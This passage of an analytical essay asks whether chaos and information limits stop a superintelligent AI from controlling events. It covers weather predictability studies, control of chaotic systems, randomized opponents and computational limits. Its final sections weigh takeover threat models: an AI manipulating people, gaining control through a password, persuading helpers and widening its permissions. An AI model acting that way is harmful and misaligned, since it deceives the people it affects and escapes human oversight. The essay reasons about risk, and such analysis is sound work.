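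Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge that limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched the actual weather in 2020. The best versions kept some skill for 33 days and useful skill for 27.5 days. Nobody could make these forecasts in advance, because the method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions.

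After four days, the same starting conditions had cut the error of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so part of the adjustment probably corrected GraphCast's own mistakes. The experiment may also partly demonstrate control, because well-chosen nudges at the start of a chaotic simulation can bring it close to an outcome that the experimenter already knows.

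AI weather models may also be unreliable for estimating the limit. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models usually lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward 24 hours at a time stays useful for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version, in which small errors grow much faster, stays useful for only 2.0 days. Slow error growth in a model is therefore weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the atmosphere.

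Their paper also shows how a supposed limit can fail. By an earlier estimate, forecasting from past data alone would require 10³⁰ years of records, but current AI models need about 40. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches for a past day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn rules that apply to days they have never seen, and they can ignore much of the small-scale detail.

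### Controlling what nobody can forecast

A controller can gather precision as it goes, whereas a long forecast needs all its precision at the start. Suppose an object's distance from its target doubles every hour. If an agent places the object within a millimetre of the target and then leaves it alone, the object may be a metre away after ten hours. If the agent instead measures the position to within a millimetre every hour, and can move the object two millimetres, it keeps the object within two millimetres of the target indefinitely. The agent uses one new bit per doubling, the minimum under the data rate theorem, and never has to forecast more than an hour ahead.

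Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, applied this idea to a simulated cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller used a one-hour forecast to decide where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. They tried six versions, from one that treated almost the whole area around the storm to one that treated only a few spots. All but the most restricted version weakened the storm. The controller may need to treat less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, whereas an earlier proposal to cool the ocean needed around 100,000.

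Although small compared with a cyclone, these corrections remove about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is nearly 300,000 tonnes of water. The controller also received hourly readings from about a million points in the simulation. A superintelligence with the same software would still need instruments to take these readings and some way to remove the water.

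Attempts to change real weather have achieved much less. Project Stormfury dropped silver iodide into hurricanes in the 1960s and 1970s, without a confirmed effect on their strength. Japan now has a research programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, as *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes.

An agent that controls only part of a chaotic system also has to deal with errors coming from the rest of it. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, simulated a controller that tried to make a region covering 1/256 of the total area follow a chosen path. The controller succeeded until errors growing outside the region flowed in. In Sawada's approximate formula, the time before control fails grows with the logarithm of the controller's strength, so each doubling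 in strength adds the same amount of time. Control lasts longer if the chosen path differs from the natural one only inside the region.

Some local control can still last. In the formula, outside errors keep growing, but real errors stop growing once they are as large as ordinary variations in the weather. A strong enough controller can counteract errors of that size, which is why a heater can keep a room at 20°C all winter.

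Some chaotic systems can be made predictable without any measurements. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which stands upright if its support vibrates fast enough. The vibration removes the chaos, so an agent doesn't need to observe the pendulum and keep correcting its motion.

Readers of the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* debated what this means for people. One called chaotic systems "steerable" because someone who knows their state can move them a long way with a weak push. Another agreed that this works, but only if the intervention continues. If a manipulator has to keep correcting a person's course, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to end the influence.

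### Opponents who roll dice

The same discussion pointed out that other agents, unlike the weather, can notice the AI's influence and counteract it. They may need less intelligence to do so if they see the results sooner, and they can base their decisions on random numbers that the AI can neither predict nor influence.

Suppose a fugitive rolls an eight-sided die to decide which of a building's eight exits to use. A pursuer who can watch only one exit catches the fugitive one time in eight, however intelligent the pursuer is, because nothing the pursuer knows gives any information about the roll. But the pursuer may be able to lock some of the doors, which doesn't require predicting the roll. With six locked, the chance of a catch rises to one in two, and with seven locked, a catch is certain. The uncertainty about which exit the fugitive will use falls from 3 bits to 1 and then to 0.

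Randomness helps only someone who still has several good options. A chess beginner who chooses moves by rolling dice is as unpredictable as possible, but a strong player has a good answer to nearly every move. For people facing a more capable opponent, keeping good options open is probably more useful than being hard to predict.

### Information without the computation to use it

Mutual information measures what the data could reveal, whether or not anyone can work it out. For example, someone who intercepts a long encrypted letter usually has enough information to determine a 128-bit key, because only one key turns the letter into sensible text. But if Colossus 2 could test one key per operation, trying them all would take about 5 billion years. If it worked at the Landauer limit and erased one bit per key, it would still take 33 years. Nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

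Takahashi and Hayashi use a measure that takes this into account. They take the shortest description of some data that a program with limited resources can find, and divide it into a model and a remainder that looks random. For example, a short program can produce a billion digits that look random to an observer who cannot work out the program from them. For that observer, almost all the digits belong to the remainder. An observer with more computing power might be able to describe them in a few lines of code.

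Extra information can make a real system's forecasts worse, although an ideal forecaster would ignore details that did not help. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained one AI on slow, large-scale changes and another on every scale of motion. The second had far more information, but its forecasts of the large scales were about seven times worse.

### Whether the limits protect anyone

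Plans that depend on one precise intervention and no further contact are the least worrying. An AI cannot script next year's events by saying one sentence today. It would have to know the starting conditions more precisely than it could, its influence would fade at each step, and people would react in ways it did not foresee. Greater intelligence cannot make up for measurements that nobody has made. An AI with a distant goal therefore has to keep observing and acting, which gives people a chance to notice it and cut it off.

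Heninger and Johnson add that some human behaviour may be inherently unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says it is clearly false that human behaviour in general is inherently unpredictable, since we can predict some of what people do long in advance.

The reply is that an AI doesn't need to be close to omnipotent to be dangerous. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* points out that if chaos made planning impossible for an AI, it would make planning impossible for humans too. People build roofs even though they can't forecast next month's weather. One LessWrong reader noted that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, rather than predicting a long series of bounces. Another observed that human manipulators succeed without predicting exactly how their victims will respond.

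The limits on information are also very loose compared with what it takes to do harm. At its limit of 36 million bits per hour, this AI would need five milliseconds to send the 50-bit password that gave an agent control of a million bits. A defender therefore cannot rely on that limit to prevent harm.

A third reader imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion exceptionally able people at 100 times human speed, making it far more capable than humanity, though not omniscient. At the brain's energy efficiency, it would need 2 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly a thousand times humanity's present energy use, so energy would limit this version. The 52 million brains that New Carlisle could power at normal speed are a much smaller workforce, but they could still do a great deal of harm if they had a single aim.

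Both arguments are sound because they concern different kinds of plan. The limits rule out a plan that relies on a long, unattended chain of precise effects, but they barely constrain an agent that uses existing passwords, machines and institutions and checks its progress along the way.

For most such plans, the first limit is probably access, meaning which accounts and equipment the AI can use, whom it can persuade, and how soon it sees the results. Missing measurements are the first limit on a month-ahead weather forecast, and computation is the first limit on reading a well-encrypted message without the key. The Landauer limit and Lloyd's limits are much further away. It is therefore best to start an estimate of what a particular AI system could do with its permissions, including any it could gain by finding a password or persuading someone to help.
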